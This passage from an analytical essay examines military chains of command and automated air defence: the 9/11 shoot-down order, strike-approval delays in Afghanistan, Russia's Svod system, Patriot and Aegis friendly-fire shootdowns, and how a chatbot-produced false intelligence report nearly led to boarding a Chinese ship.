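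The order to shoot did not pass smoothly down the chain of command. Between 10:10 and 10:15, Vice President Dick Cheney, in a shelter under the White House, authorised fighters to engage an aircraft that staff believed was approaching. It was probably Flight 93, which had already crashed. Cheney said the president had approved the idea in an earlier call. The 9/11 Commission found no document recording that call, though the records were incomplete. The president confirmed the order in another call at 10:18. The secretary of defense, normally next in the chain after the president, first discussed the order with Cheney at 10:39.

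The northeastern sector received the order at 10:31, between 16 and 21 minutes after Cheney gave it. The sector's officers did not pass it on because they were unsure what it meant or how the pilots should carry it out. Shortly after 10:10, the sector had told the pilots over Washington that they had no clearance to shoot, and the only orders the pilots received were to identify aircraft by type and tail number. Cheney nevertheless told the secretary of defense that the pilots had their instructions, and that he understood they had already "taken a couple of aircraft out". Sah and Stiglitz observe that nobody communicates what they know perfectly to another person, and in this case relaying the order both delayed it and obscured its meaning.

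Meanwhile, a second group of fighters was taking off from Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. Their commander had heard second-hand that the Secret Service, which protects the president, wanted aircraft in the air. An agent then relayed instructions that a colleague at the White House said came from Cheney. The commander took them to mean "weapons free" and left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot, so two groups of armed pilots were circling Washington under very different rules. The president and vice president told the Commission they had not known about the Andrews fighters, and the Commission found no evidence that NORAD's headquarters or the Pentagon's command centre knew of them that morning.

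The military response to the September 11 hijackings only partly supports the claim that a rigid hierarchy both acts too late and gets bypassed. Slow approval to shoot did not cause the military to miss any of the four aircraft. The air defence sector had no advance notice of three of them and could not find the first. Controllers tracking the aircraft that hit the Pentagon lost it from their radar, then searched to the west while it flew east. The hierarchy failed most clearly at passing on information and requests for help.

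Approval might have mattered if Flight 93 had kept flying. The 9/11 Commission estimates that the plane would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, at least eight minutes before the shoot-down order reached the air defence sector. NORAD officials maintained that they would have stopped the plane anyway, but the Commission doubted this.

Bypassing the levels of approval allowed Boston to give the military its only useful warning, but it also allowed aircraft to launch from Andrews under a permissive order without the knowledge of the people coordinating the defence. Nobody fired that morning, but an unauthorised shot could easily have happened in those conditions.

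### Targets that moved on

Forces attacking a moving target often have only until it drives away. The best-known example is from the start of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001, when American forces believed they had found the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reach-Forward* (2002), the vehicles around his compound had dispersed and Omar had gone by the time senior commanders approved a strike. Buncombe's *CIA 'had the opportunity, but not the authority'* (2001) gave much the same explanation at the time.

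In *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike*, Wood (2015) blames a botched missile attack by a CIA drone for losing the chance to hit the target. The air force general in charge of the bombing was so angry that he was ready to call off the opening campaign unless he gained control of the drone. In this account, the problem was a shot fired from outside the general's chain of command, much like the danger over Washington four weeks earlier. The case is too disputed to be good evidence that slow approval let a target escape.

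The evidence of delay is firmer for a convoy near Kandahar. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the war from Florida, conceded that his forces may well have watched it for three and a half hours before attacking. He said they first had to establish whether vehicles on those roads were friendly or hostile, since aid convoys also used the roads. They did eventually attack, so the delay did not lose them the target.

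The delay was part of a wider pattern. RAND's *Operation Enduring Freedom*, a 2005 research brief, describes a "target-approval bottleneck" at Franks's headquarters, eight time zones from the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia. Even in zones set aside for attacks on Taliban and al Qaeda forces, crews needed approval from headquarters before attacking. RAND's *Air Power Against Terror* attributes this to uncertainty about where friendly Afghan fighters and allied special forces were. According to the brief, many airmen believed that the restrictions let enemy leaders escape. They may have been right, but the brief does not count the leaders who got away, and RAND carried out the study for the air force component of Franks's command.

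Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* describes a B-52 strike with a short approval chain that took 19 minutes. A controller on the ground could see the target clearly and already had authority to order attacks on certain kinds of targets in that area. In the 1999 Kosovo war, by comparison, more than a dozen governments had a say, and approving a fixed target took an average of 14 days. Fixed targets such as buildings can't move away during the delay, so the figure shows how slow shared approval can be but not how many targets were lost because of it.

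Delay can also occur when too few people have the authority to approve a strike. During the war against the Islamic State group, commanders gradually delegated approval of strikes from a three-star general to one-star generals and then to colonels. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, only the delegation to colonels provided enough officers to approve strikes around the clock. The worked example assumes that someone is always available at each level, but in practice availability depends on sleep and staffing.

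Better communications can speed up each approval but also add more levels of approval. In the 1991 Gulf War, the theatre commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, did not monitor air strikes in real time or personally approve target lists once the war had begun. Ten years later, live drone video and satellite links allowed Franks's staff in Florida to approve or refuse individual strikes in Afghanistan. In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) warn that faster networks and automation may draw still more decisions up to political and strategic leaders. They warn that this may weaken mission command, in which commanders set an aim and let subordinates choose how to achieve it.

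### What review has stopped

In Kosovo, pilots often had to ask the air operations centre for permission to attack vehicles they had just spotted. A-10 pilots complained that this made them miss opportunities. But in one case, close-up drone video showed a civilian farm tractor near a Serb armoured vehicle, and the centre refused to clear an aircraft to strike. The extra level of approval was useful because staff at the centre could see something that the level below may have missed, which made their judgement closer to independent, in the terms of the worked example.

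Allied governments also stopped strikes in that war, sometimes so late that aircraft had to turn back on their way to the target. Some governments refused for political reasons, as with radars in Montenegro, and others because they feared killing civilians, as with a television transmitter in a crowded part of a city. These refusals are hard to classify as errors caught or opportunities lost, because the governments and the air commanders disagreed about what made a good target.

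On 11 September, the failure to pass on the shoot-down order may have prevented a disaster. At about 10:30, the White House shelter heard of another hijacked aircraft, only five to ten miles away, and Cheney again authorised a shoot-down. The aircraft turned out to be a medical helicopter. Earlier that morning, the sector had also received false reports that American 11 was still flying towards Washington and that hijackers had seized a Delta airliner. With so many false alarms and thousands of civilian aircraft in the air, holding fire by default was probably right, even though it would have left Washington exposed to a fifth hijacked aircraft. However, the helicopter was safe because of confusion, and nobody had reviewed the order and found the mistake.

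The evidence on review is likely to show its delays more than its benefits. A pilot who watches a target escape while waiting for approval knows what the delay did and has reason to complain. When a reviewer stops a mistaken strike, often nobody learns for certain that it would have been a mistake, and the people it would have killed never hear of it. Counting complaints in military magazines would therefore make layers of approval look worse than they are.

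More time does not guarantee better review, though. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Mahshie (2021), in *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, reports that a strike cell in Qatar made a series of assumptions over eight hours before the attack. Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Eight hours is 480 times the budget in the worked example, but a team with this bias can use all of that time to become more certain of its first guess.

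### Svod and Russia's slow chain of command

A force that finds its chain of command too slow can also try to speed up the work that comes before approval. Some analysts think this is why Russia developed Svod, a software system that its defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced in August 2025. *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called Svod*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, describes it as a decision-support tool for tactical commanders that combines data from sources such as satellites and aerial reconnaissance. The article summarises a January 2026 Forbes analysis, which argues that Svod is meant to compensate for rigid top-down command, slow decisions and a shortage of experienced junior officers after the army's rapid expansion. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* (2026) also cites military analysts who name Russian officers' failure to decide in time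 as one motive.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* emphasises a different cause. Russia had spent about two decades trying to build one digital system to connect every level of command, and an earlier tactical version had unreliable data links and weak resistance to jamming. Combat in Ukraine then pushed the armed forces towards smaller programs for specific jobs. Glaz/Groza, another of these programs, turns drone footage into targeting data for artillery and has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes. CSIS is unsure whether Svod is new or a reworking of earlier projects.

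The two explanations are compatible, since the earlier system was also meant to speed up decisions. However, both come from outside observers, and nobody has shown that slow approval led the ministry to order Svod. Better evidence supports the view that Russia has changed its software more readily than its hierarchy. RUSI's *Russia's Selective Adaptation* (2026) finds that the Russian military adapts rapidly in tactics and technology but is "terribly slow" in organisation. According to CSIS, Russian doctrine leaves formal authority for decisions with human commanders. According to the Forbes analysis, which MEXC reposted, Svod allows some tactical flexibility while control stays centralised.

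The worked example shows why this might appeal to a centralised army. If software detected each threat 30 seconds earlier, the time budget would grow from 60 to 90 seconds, and the three-level chain would finish in time in 58% of cases instead of 32%. Removing one level instead would raise the figure to 59%, but a commander would have to give up a veto, and 4% of false alarms would get through instead of 0.8%. Keeping all three levels preserves the stronger filter only if the officers go on judging for themselves, and Project Ploughshares warns that systems like Svod can encourage automation bias, particularly under time pressure. If all three officers adopted the software's verdict in 30% of cases, the chain would be faster but would approve 31% of the false alarms that it finished considering in time.

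## Air defence crews and automated fire: Patriot and Aegis

Patriot is a land-based missile battery used by the US Army, and Aegis is the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Both have recommended targets to their crews since the 1980s, and both can also fire without waiting for an order. Their crews have shot down an airliner and at least three friendly aircraft. In most of these cases, investigators later established how much time the crew had, whom it could ask and what its screens showed.

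### What the machines do and what they leave to the crew

Patriot and Aegis both separate identifying a track from firing at it, and a crew can automate one without the other. In their 2024 brief, Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems' options, which are nearly the same. Either the crew or the computer can label a track, using its position, speed, electronic emissions and any reply to an "identification, friend or foe" (IFF) query. Aegis divides the automatic work further, into functions that the crew can switch on separately. One sends IFF queries to everything in a chosen area, another assigns labels, and a third deletes tracks that look like clutter.

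Patriot and Aegis both hold fire by default in semi-automatic mode and fire by default in automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, calls its automatic mode mostly "all-or-none". Once that mode is on, he writes, operators have few chances to influence an engagement, although they can halt it or abort a missile in flight.

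One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of this mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Nearly everything Safeguard detected there during an attack would have been hostile, and a single missile that got through could have destroyed a city. Patriot's radar covers lower airspace, where friendly aircraft fly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage every step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic. The Army was pleased with the results, and by 2002 its official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

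### The Tornado

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Patriot had not been assigned to shoot down aircraft, but its batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft that spring after the system classified each one as a missile.

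The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the air force's board of inquiry found.

Ground crew had checked the aircraft's IFF before the engines started, and it worked. It later failed, most likely because it lost power, and the cockpit gave no warning. The crew could have followed a procedure for returning without IFF, but only if they had known that theirs had failed. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, and the board thought they should have reflected what Iraq was known to have.

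The battery's screen now showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at it. The crew sent an encrypted IFF query and got no reply. They could not try the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. A transponder without power might not have answered that query either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

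The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to spotting false alarms. The crew fired, and both men in the Tornado died. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British board listed that failure as only one of eight contributory factors, alongside the rules of engagement, the crew's training and air routes planned without regard to where the Patriot batteries were.

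By the definitions used earlier, this was authorised but mistaken fire. The crew followed the self-defence rules then in force and did not need anyone's approval to fire, so slow approval played no part. A direct link to headquarters might still have saved the aircraft, because someone there might have known that a Tornado was returning.

It is less clear how much of the decision the crew made. The defence news site Breaking Defense says the batteries were in automatic mode at the time, but according to the British summary, the crew launched the missile. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. If that was true of the Tornado, someone had a minute to consider the shot and approved the computer's error.

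### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could keep tracking and planning, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. If nobody acted by the deadline, the system now held fire instead of launching.

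On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, adds that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only meant the batteries to prepare, but they were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

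The interceptor was a PAC-3, the newest type, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. Instead of a ballistic missile, the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

American doctrine separates the power to prepare a shot from the power to order it, as the air base example showed. On the night White died, the batteries were in a mode that removed this separation, so an officer who prepared a shot also ordered it. The safeguard depended on everyone remembering which mode the batteries were in when they had the least time to think. Hawley believes that the director either did not know the mode or forgot it.

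Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives a different account of the same launch. It cites a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation, which found that the operator accepted Patriot's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". That would be an ordinary case of automation bias, whereas Hawley describes a launch that nobody meant to order.

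The official findings do little to settle the matter. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary did not explain how. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the summary's release took more than 20 months because the head of Central Command had asked for a review of the findings. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it judged that he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

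The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, responded to the two mistaken shots by taking away all of the batteries' engagement authority, even in self-defence. They could fire only when an Air Force controller specifically authorised it. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time for that, and says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of a hierarchy reducing the risk of mistaken fire by accepting that approval would often come too late. No more ballistic missiles came, so the new arrangement was never tested. Similar restrictions still applied when Hawley wrote in 2017.

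### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting. Patriot batteries engaged all nine, with eight clear successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by single aircraft). The Board put the ratio at roughly 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile.

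With a ratio like that, a large share of threat labels are false even when the software is very accurate. If the system wrongly labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile once in every 10,000 sorties, for example, 41,000 sorties would produce about four false threats alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of all threat labels would be wrong. An operator who heard the one-in-10,000 figure could easily conclude that a threat label was 99.99% certain.

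| Real missiles | Friendly sorties | False threats (1 in 10,000) | Share of threat labels that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 41,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 15 | 41,000 | 4.1 | 21% |
| 900 | 41,000 | 4.1 | 0.5% |

The middle row is included because the figure of nine counts only the missiles that Patriot crews engaged. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews did not fire at six more Iraqi missiles because of where those missiles were going to land. The last row shows an imaginary war with a hundred times as many missiles, though the software and error rate are the same in every row. In that war, it would be sensible to fire at every track labelled a missile, and the Board says that Patriot's largely automatic procedures were suited to such heavy missile attacks.

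The real error rate is hard to state, partly because each aircraft could come into view of several batteries. With some 60 batteries deployed, the Board thought there might have been millions of occasions for a mistake. If there were four million, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce the four false threats. The anti-radiation missile label, which led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew, may have been even more likely to be false. If Iraq fired no such missiles at Patriot batteries, every one of these labels was false, however good the software was.

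The actual record is close to the illustration. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. Patriot killed three coalition airmen, and the nine missiles it engaged killed nobody. These figures don't show that Patriot took more lives than it saved, because nobody knows how many people those missiles would have killed if unopposed.

A human check can be worthwhile under these conditions. The hypothetical officer in the worked example, who approves fire on 90% of real threats and 20% of false alarms, would cut the four false shots to about one but let about one of the nine missiles through. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on where the missile lands and what it carries, and in 2003 the coalition feared chemical warheads.

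### How the Army trained its crews to trust

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked in an email how crews could be vigilant at the right moment in a job that was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, whose laboratory then studied the shootings, thinks the Army was asking for something people can't do. People are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and slow to regain their understanding of a situation when the machine goes wrong.

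Hawley blames the Army's choices more than its soldiers. After the Gulf War, the Army reduced its Patriot crews' experience and training. The remaining training was mostly what the Army's own board of inquiry called "rote drills", and the Army treated success in them as proof of readiness. Official policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term, and Hawley says that in practice it could mean little more than having a "warm body" at the console. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

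Hawley has an interest in showing that he was right, because he had warned the Army against the automatic mode since before the Gulf War and set out the risks in an unpublished paper in 1992. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised how crews learned to trust the system. Hawley does accept some automation. He writes that operators who supervise the system too closely could be overwhelmed in a mass attack by ballistic missiles.

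The Army has since added checks on the decision to fire, and training now includes incidents like those of 2003 and teaches crews to question the system's labels. Hawley found the changes too small. Training was still short for such a complex job, and crews moved to other posts before they became proficient. During tests of new software, the same kinds of incidents still happened when events departed from the script.

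A later Army manual, which Brookings quotes, allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce friendly fire. Crews may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. The restriction protects an aircraft only if the system identifies it as one. In 2003 the system mistook a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, and the manual would still let a crew use automatic mode after such an error.

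### The Navy's different habits

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to argue that an organisation can build automation bias into the way it works. The two systems have similar functions, but the Navy has its Aegis crews do much more of the identification than Patriot crews do. In a typical Aegis engagement, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a track, and they can do it manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. In its training material, the Navy makes the people at the consoles responsible and warns them that the equipment may fail.

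That scepticism has limits. Under a 1991 Navy training manual, crews should seek more information when a contact gives no IFF reply, because the IFF may only be faulty, but if time is short they must assume that the contact is an enemy. The Patriot crew did roughly this when it treated the silent Tornado as hostile.

Delegation also differs, largely because of the distance between crews and their commanders. On a ship, the captain and the people reading the radar can work in the same room. A Patriot battery may be far from its battalion, and the Defense Science Board found that a battery on the battlefield "can be very much alone".

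This comparison can't show which approach is safer. Kahn and colleagues compare two Army shootdowns within a month in 2003 with one Navy shootdown in 1988, without counting how many tracks each service handled. The Army's batteries were also waiting for ballistic missiles, for which manual identification is much less practical. Kahn and colleagues conclude only that both approaches carry risks.

### The Vincennes and the Stark

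On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when its radar picked up an aircraft approaching from Iran. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, climbing after take-off, but the crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on the radar. Two missiles destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

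According to Ding's summary of the Navy's investigation (the Fogarty report), Aegis gave the crew accurate altitude data showing that the aircraft was climbing. The Vincennes is therefore the main counterexample to Patriot, because the crew acted against correct information from the machine. Kahn and colleagues go further and say that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. The difference matters because rejecting a correct label shows algorithm aversion, which is a different mistake from misreading a correct number under stress.

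A third possibility is that some of the crew read correct data about the wrong aircraft. Ding describes a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, in which Aegis automatically replaced the airliner's track number with one entered by another American ship, the USS Sides. The computer then gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When the crew of the Vincennes asked about the old number, they would have been told that the Navy aircraft was descending. Others think someone mistook the shrinking distance to the airliner for its altitude.

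The official explanation was "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew expected an attack and unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit. They had reason to expect one, since intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, the ship was already in a fight, and an Iraqi jet had hit the American frigate USS Stark the year before.

The Stark's crew had made the opposite mistake. They did not defend the ship in time, and 37 sailors died. The captain had a standing right of self-defence and did not need permission from above, so the late response is better evidence of slow recognition than of slow approval. A crew that remembers the Stark has good reason to fire early, but the Vincennes shows that firing early can kill civilians. Nobody can say how much the memory of the Stark influenced the Vincennes crew that day.

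Neither Kahn and colleagues nor Ding blames the Vincennes shooting on a slow chain of command. More human judgement might not have helped, since the crew already used a good deal of it and had four times as long to decide as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado.

### Were the crews set up to fail?

Ding, a political scientist, thinks inquiries should look further back than the last minutes before a shot, because the important decisions may have been made years earlier, when the software was designed. For decades the Pentagon bought software using the waterfall model, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its operators test it only after it is built. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

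His best evidence on Aegis comes from Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA in the 1970s who had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems. Jaffe pressed for a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but lost the argument. Crews had to compare altitude readings taken at different times and work out the change in their heads or on paper. The crew of the Vincennes got this judgement wrong. Three weeks after the ship shot down an airliner, the General Accounting Office, the American government's auditor, published a report criticising Aegis tests as unrealistic. Its auditors had done their interviews before the airliner was shot down, so their criticism can't be explained by hindsight.

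Testers had already found that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. According to the analyst Paul Scharre, whom Ding cites, nobody fixed this or told the operators about it in training. The encrypted IFF had performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board said it was "puzzled" that the problem had never been properly fixed. Pilots knew that Patriot radars often locked on to them. Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. No one was hurt.

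Software faults can also stop a necessary shot. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers, after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. Approval played no part in the failure. The battery's computer had run so long without a restart that a timing error had built up. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for that long.

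Ding's explanation and that of Kahn and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Poor design explains the missing indicator on Aegis and the broad missile criteria on Patriot, but not why the Army made automatic engagement the default or sent a battery to war without its communications equipment. Hawley, whose work both sides use, blames both the purchasing system and the Army's training.

They disagree about what a better crew could have achieved. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have lowered the risk much, because the crews had so little time and information to overrule the system. The British inquiry suggests otherwise for the Tornado, since waiting a little would probably have been enough to avoid shooting it down. Ding's point is stronger for the F/A-18's ghost track, and he accepts that designers would have found that fault hard to foresee.

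His choice of cases is also a limitation. He examines three accidents and one success. The success is the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which its makers adjusted with users while it was in use. Errors in scheduling flights are much easier to correct on the job than errors in deciding what to shoot down. If most military software of the period came from the same purchasing system, that system alone also can't explain why some crews made fatal errors when most did not.

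### The Gettysburg and the losses over Kuwait

A month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, the Navy again shot down an aircraft by mistake. On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had identified the jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy also described a "near miss of another" jet, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship targeted a third but did not fire on it.

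The Navy released its findings in December 2025. Investigators wrote that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They judged his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, and thought that action at several levels could have prevented it. In a statement quoted by the defence publication Janes, the Navy blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on board, meaning that subordinates did not challenge the captain firmly enough.

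The captain himself decided to fire, so slow approval from above does not explain this shot. The findings fit the earlier experiments in which a second person did not reliably catch errors, although a warship's command team is far larger and better trained. It is less clear whether the crew was following Aegis or misreading it. The Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi reports that the investigation also found problems with the ship's equipment, so the people on board were not the only cause.

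Even less is known about three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026, during the war with Iran. Britzky, Regan and colleagues (2026), in *Three US fighter jets accidentally shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses*, quote Central Command as saying that Kuwaiti air defences shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. In September, Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported that Congressional Research Service data also attributed the losses to friendly fire.

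The "air defences" that hit the three jets may have been a fighter aircraft rather than a missile battery on the ground. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired three missiles and hit all three jets. It says Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the F-15Es hostile when the jets appeared on radar. Central Command declined to comment. If the sources are right, a person fired each missile, but it is still unclear who or what labelled the jets as hostile and how long the pilot had to check.

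## How machine errors pass up the chain of command

A Patriot crew sees the computer's label on screen beside the track's speed and height, but a commander several levels up usually sees a report that someone else wrote. In that report, a doubtful result from a machine may look like an established fact.

### How a guess turns into a fact

Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot reads a ship's cargo list and identifies one item as a part for enriching uranium, with a 70% chance of being right. It also links the buyer to a weapons programme, with an 80% chance of being right. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. The analyst writes that the ship is "probably" carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, which is fair. A headquarters then puts the finding in its daily summary and drops "probably" to save space. Nobody has lied or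 added any evidence, but the commander who reads the summary sees a 56% chance presented as a certainty and starts planning to stop the ship.

The source of a finding can be lost in the same way. If the summary does not mention the chatbot, the commander has no reason to ask what information the analyst gave it. Two headquarters may also repeat the finding, and a commander who receives both reports may count them as two sources. If one source raises the probability of a claim from 50% to 80%, a second, independent source of equal quality raises it to 94%, while a copy of the first leaves it at 80%.

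A standard format adds to the problem. Until recently, an analyst had to understand the material fairly well to write a polished intelligence report, so polish was some evidence of care. A chatbot can now write one in seconds, even if nobody has understood the material.

Each level also has some reason to assume that another has checked the report or will do so. Senior officers know that the analyst is closer to the evidence and has more time. The analyst may send out a weak report, expecting someone senior to check it before anyone acts. If each relies on the other, several approvals amount to one unchecked judgement, as when all three officers in the earlier example accepted the machine's label.

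Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, says there have always been bad intelligence officers who left out the uncertainty in a briefing or never asked where the data came from (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). In her view, AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see what lies behind it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises a similar concern that AI built into systems far from the nuclear forces themselves may give national leaders false confidence.

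Evidence of how machine errors pass up the chain of command comes from individual cases, most of which journalists have reconstructed from anonymous sources. The experiments described earlier did not test this process, because their participants saw the machine's advice directly.

### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) described one such case in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September 2026. They wrote that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

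Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account of how the report came about. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

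Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials decided to look at the report more closely. They then discovered that an AI chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation. Since officials learned of the chatbot so late, the report had probably either never mentioned it or lost that information as it passed up the chain of command.

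The account rests on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch answered CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, where it was going, or whether the analyst used a commercial or government chatbot. The type of chatbot may matter less than it seems, since a former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* described the internal tools as mostly copies of commercial products. An investigator would also need to know whether the analyst expressed any doubt in the report and who approved the boarding to say exactly where the chain failed.

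One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which is an untestable opinion about how China would have reacted. Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias, which is plausible but goes slightly beyond the evidence. The chatbot made an error, but whether the analyst also showed automation bias depends on what checks the analyst made, and the published accounts do not make that clear.

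Human review worked in this case, as someone examined the evidence and stopped the operation in time. It helped that preparing to board a ship takes far longer than the minute available to the crew that shot down the Tornado. But the success was narrow and may have depended on one person's doubts. US officials told CNN that there is no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before commanders act on it. Another source said this was not the only such error. Mistakes that nobody catches are much less likely to be reported in the news, so this case can't show how often late checks succeed.

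### Twenty people in place of 2,000

US forces now find and process targets mainly through the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. It combines data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video and radar, and recommends targets and the weapons to use on them. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, ranks targets within Maven and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Such a draft could have the same effect as the analyst's standard format, because a commander who sees a tidy legal case may assume a lawyer has thought it through.

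Maven's supporters often compare the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps with a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Kahn and colleagues, the corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of the earlier cell, which had needed more than 2,000 support staff. They also say that the time needed to target accurately fell by a factor of 100.

Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* says that the 20 soldiers achieved this in exercises, while the larger cell worked in a real war. An exercise can show that a small team produces targets quickly, but it is unlikely to include a ten-year-old mistake in a real database. Many of the 2,000 were doing work that software does well, such as moving files between systems, so the comparison does not mean that the Army removed 1,980 people who were checking for errors. It also does not show how many people still check for them.

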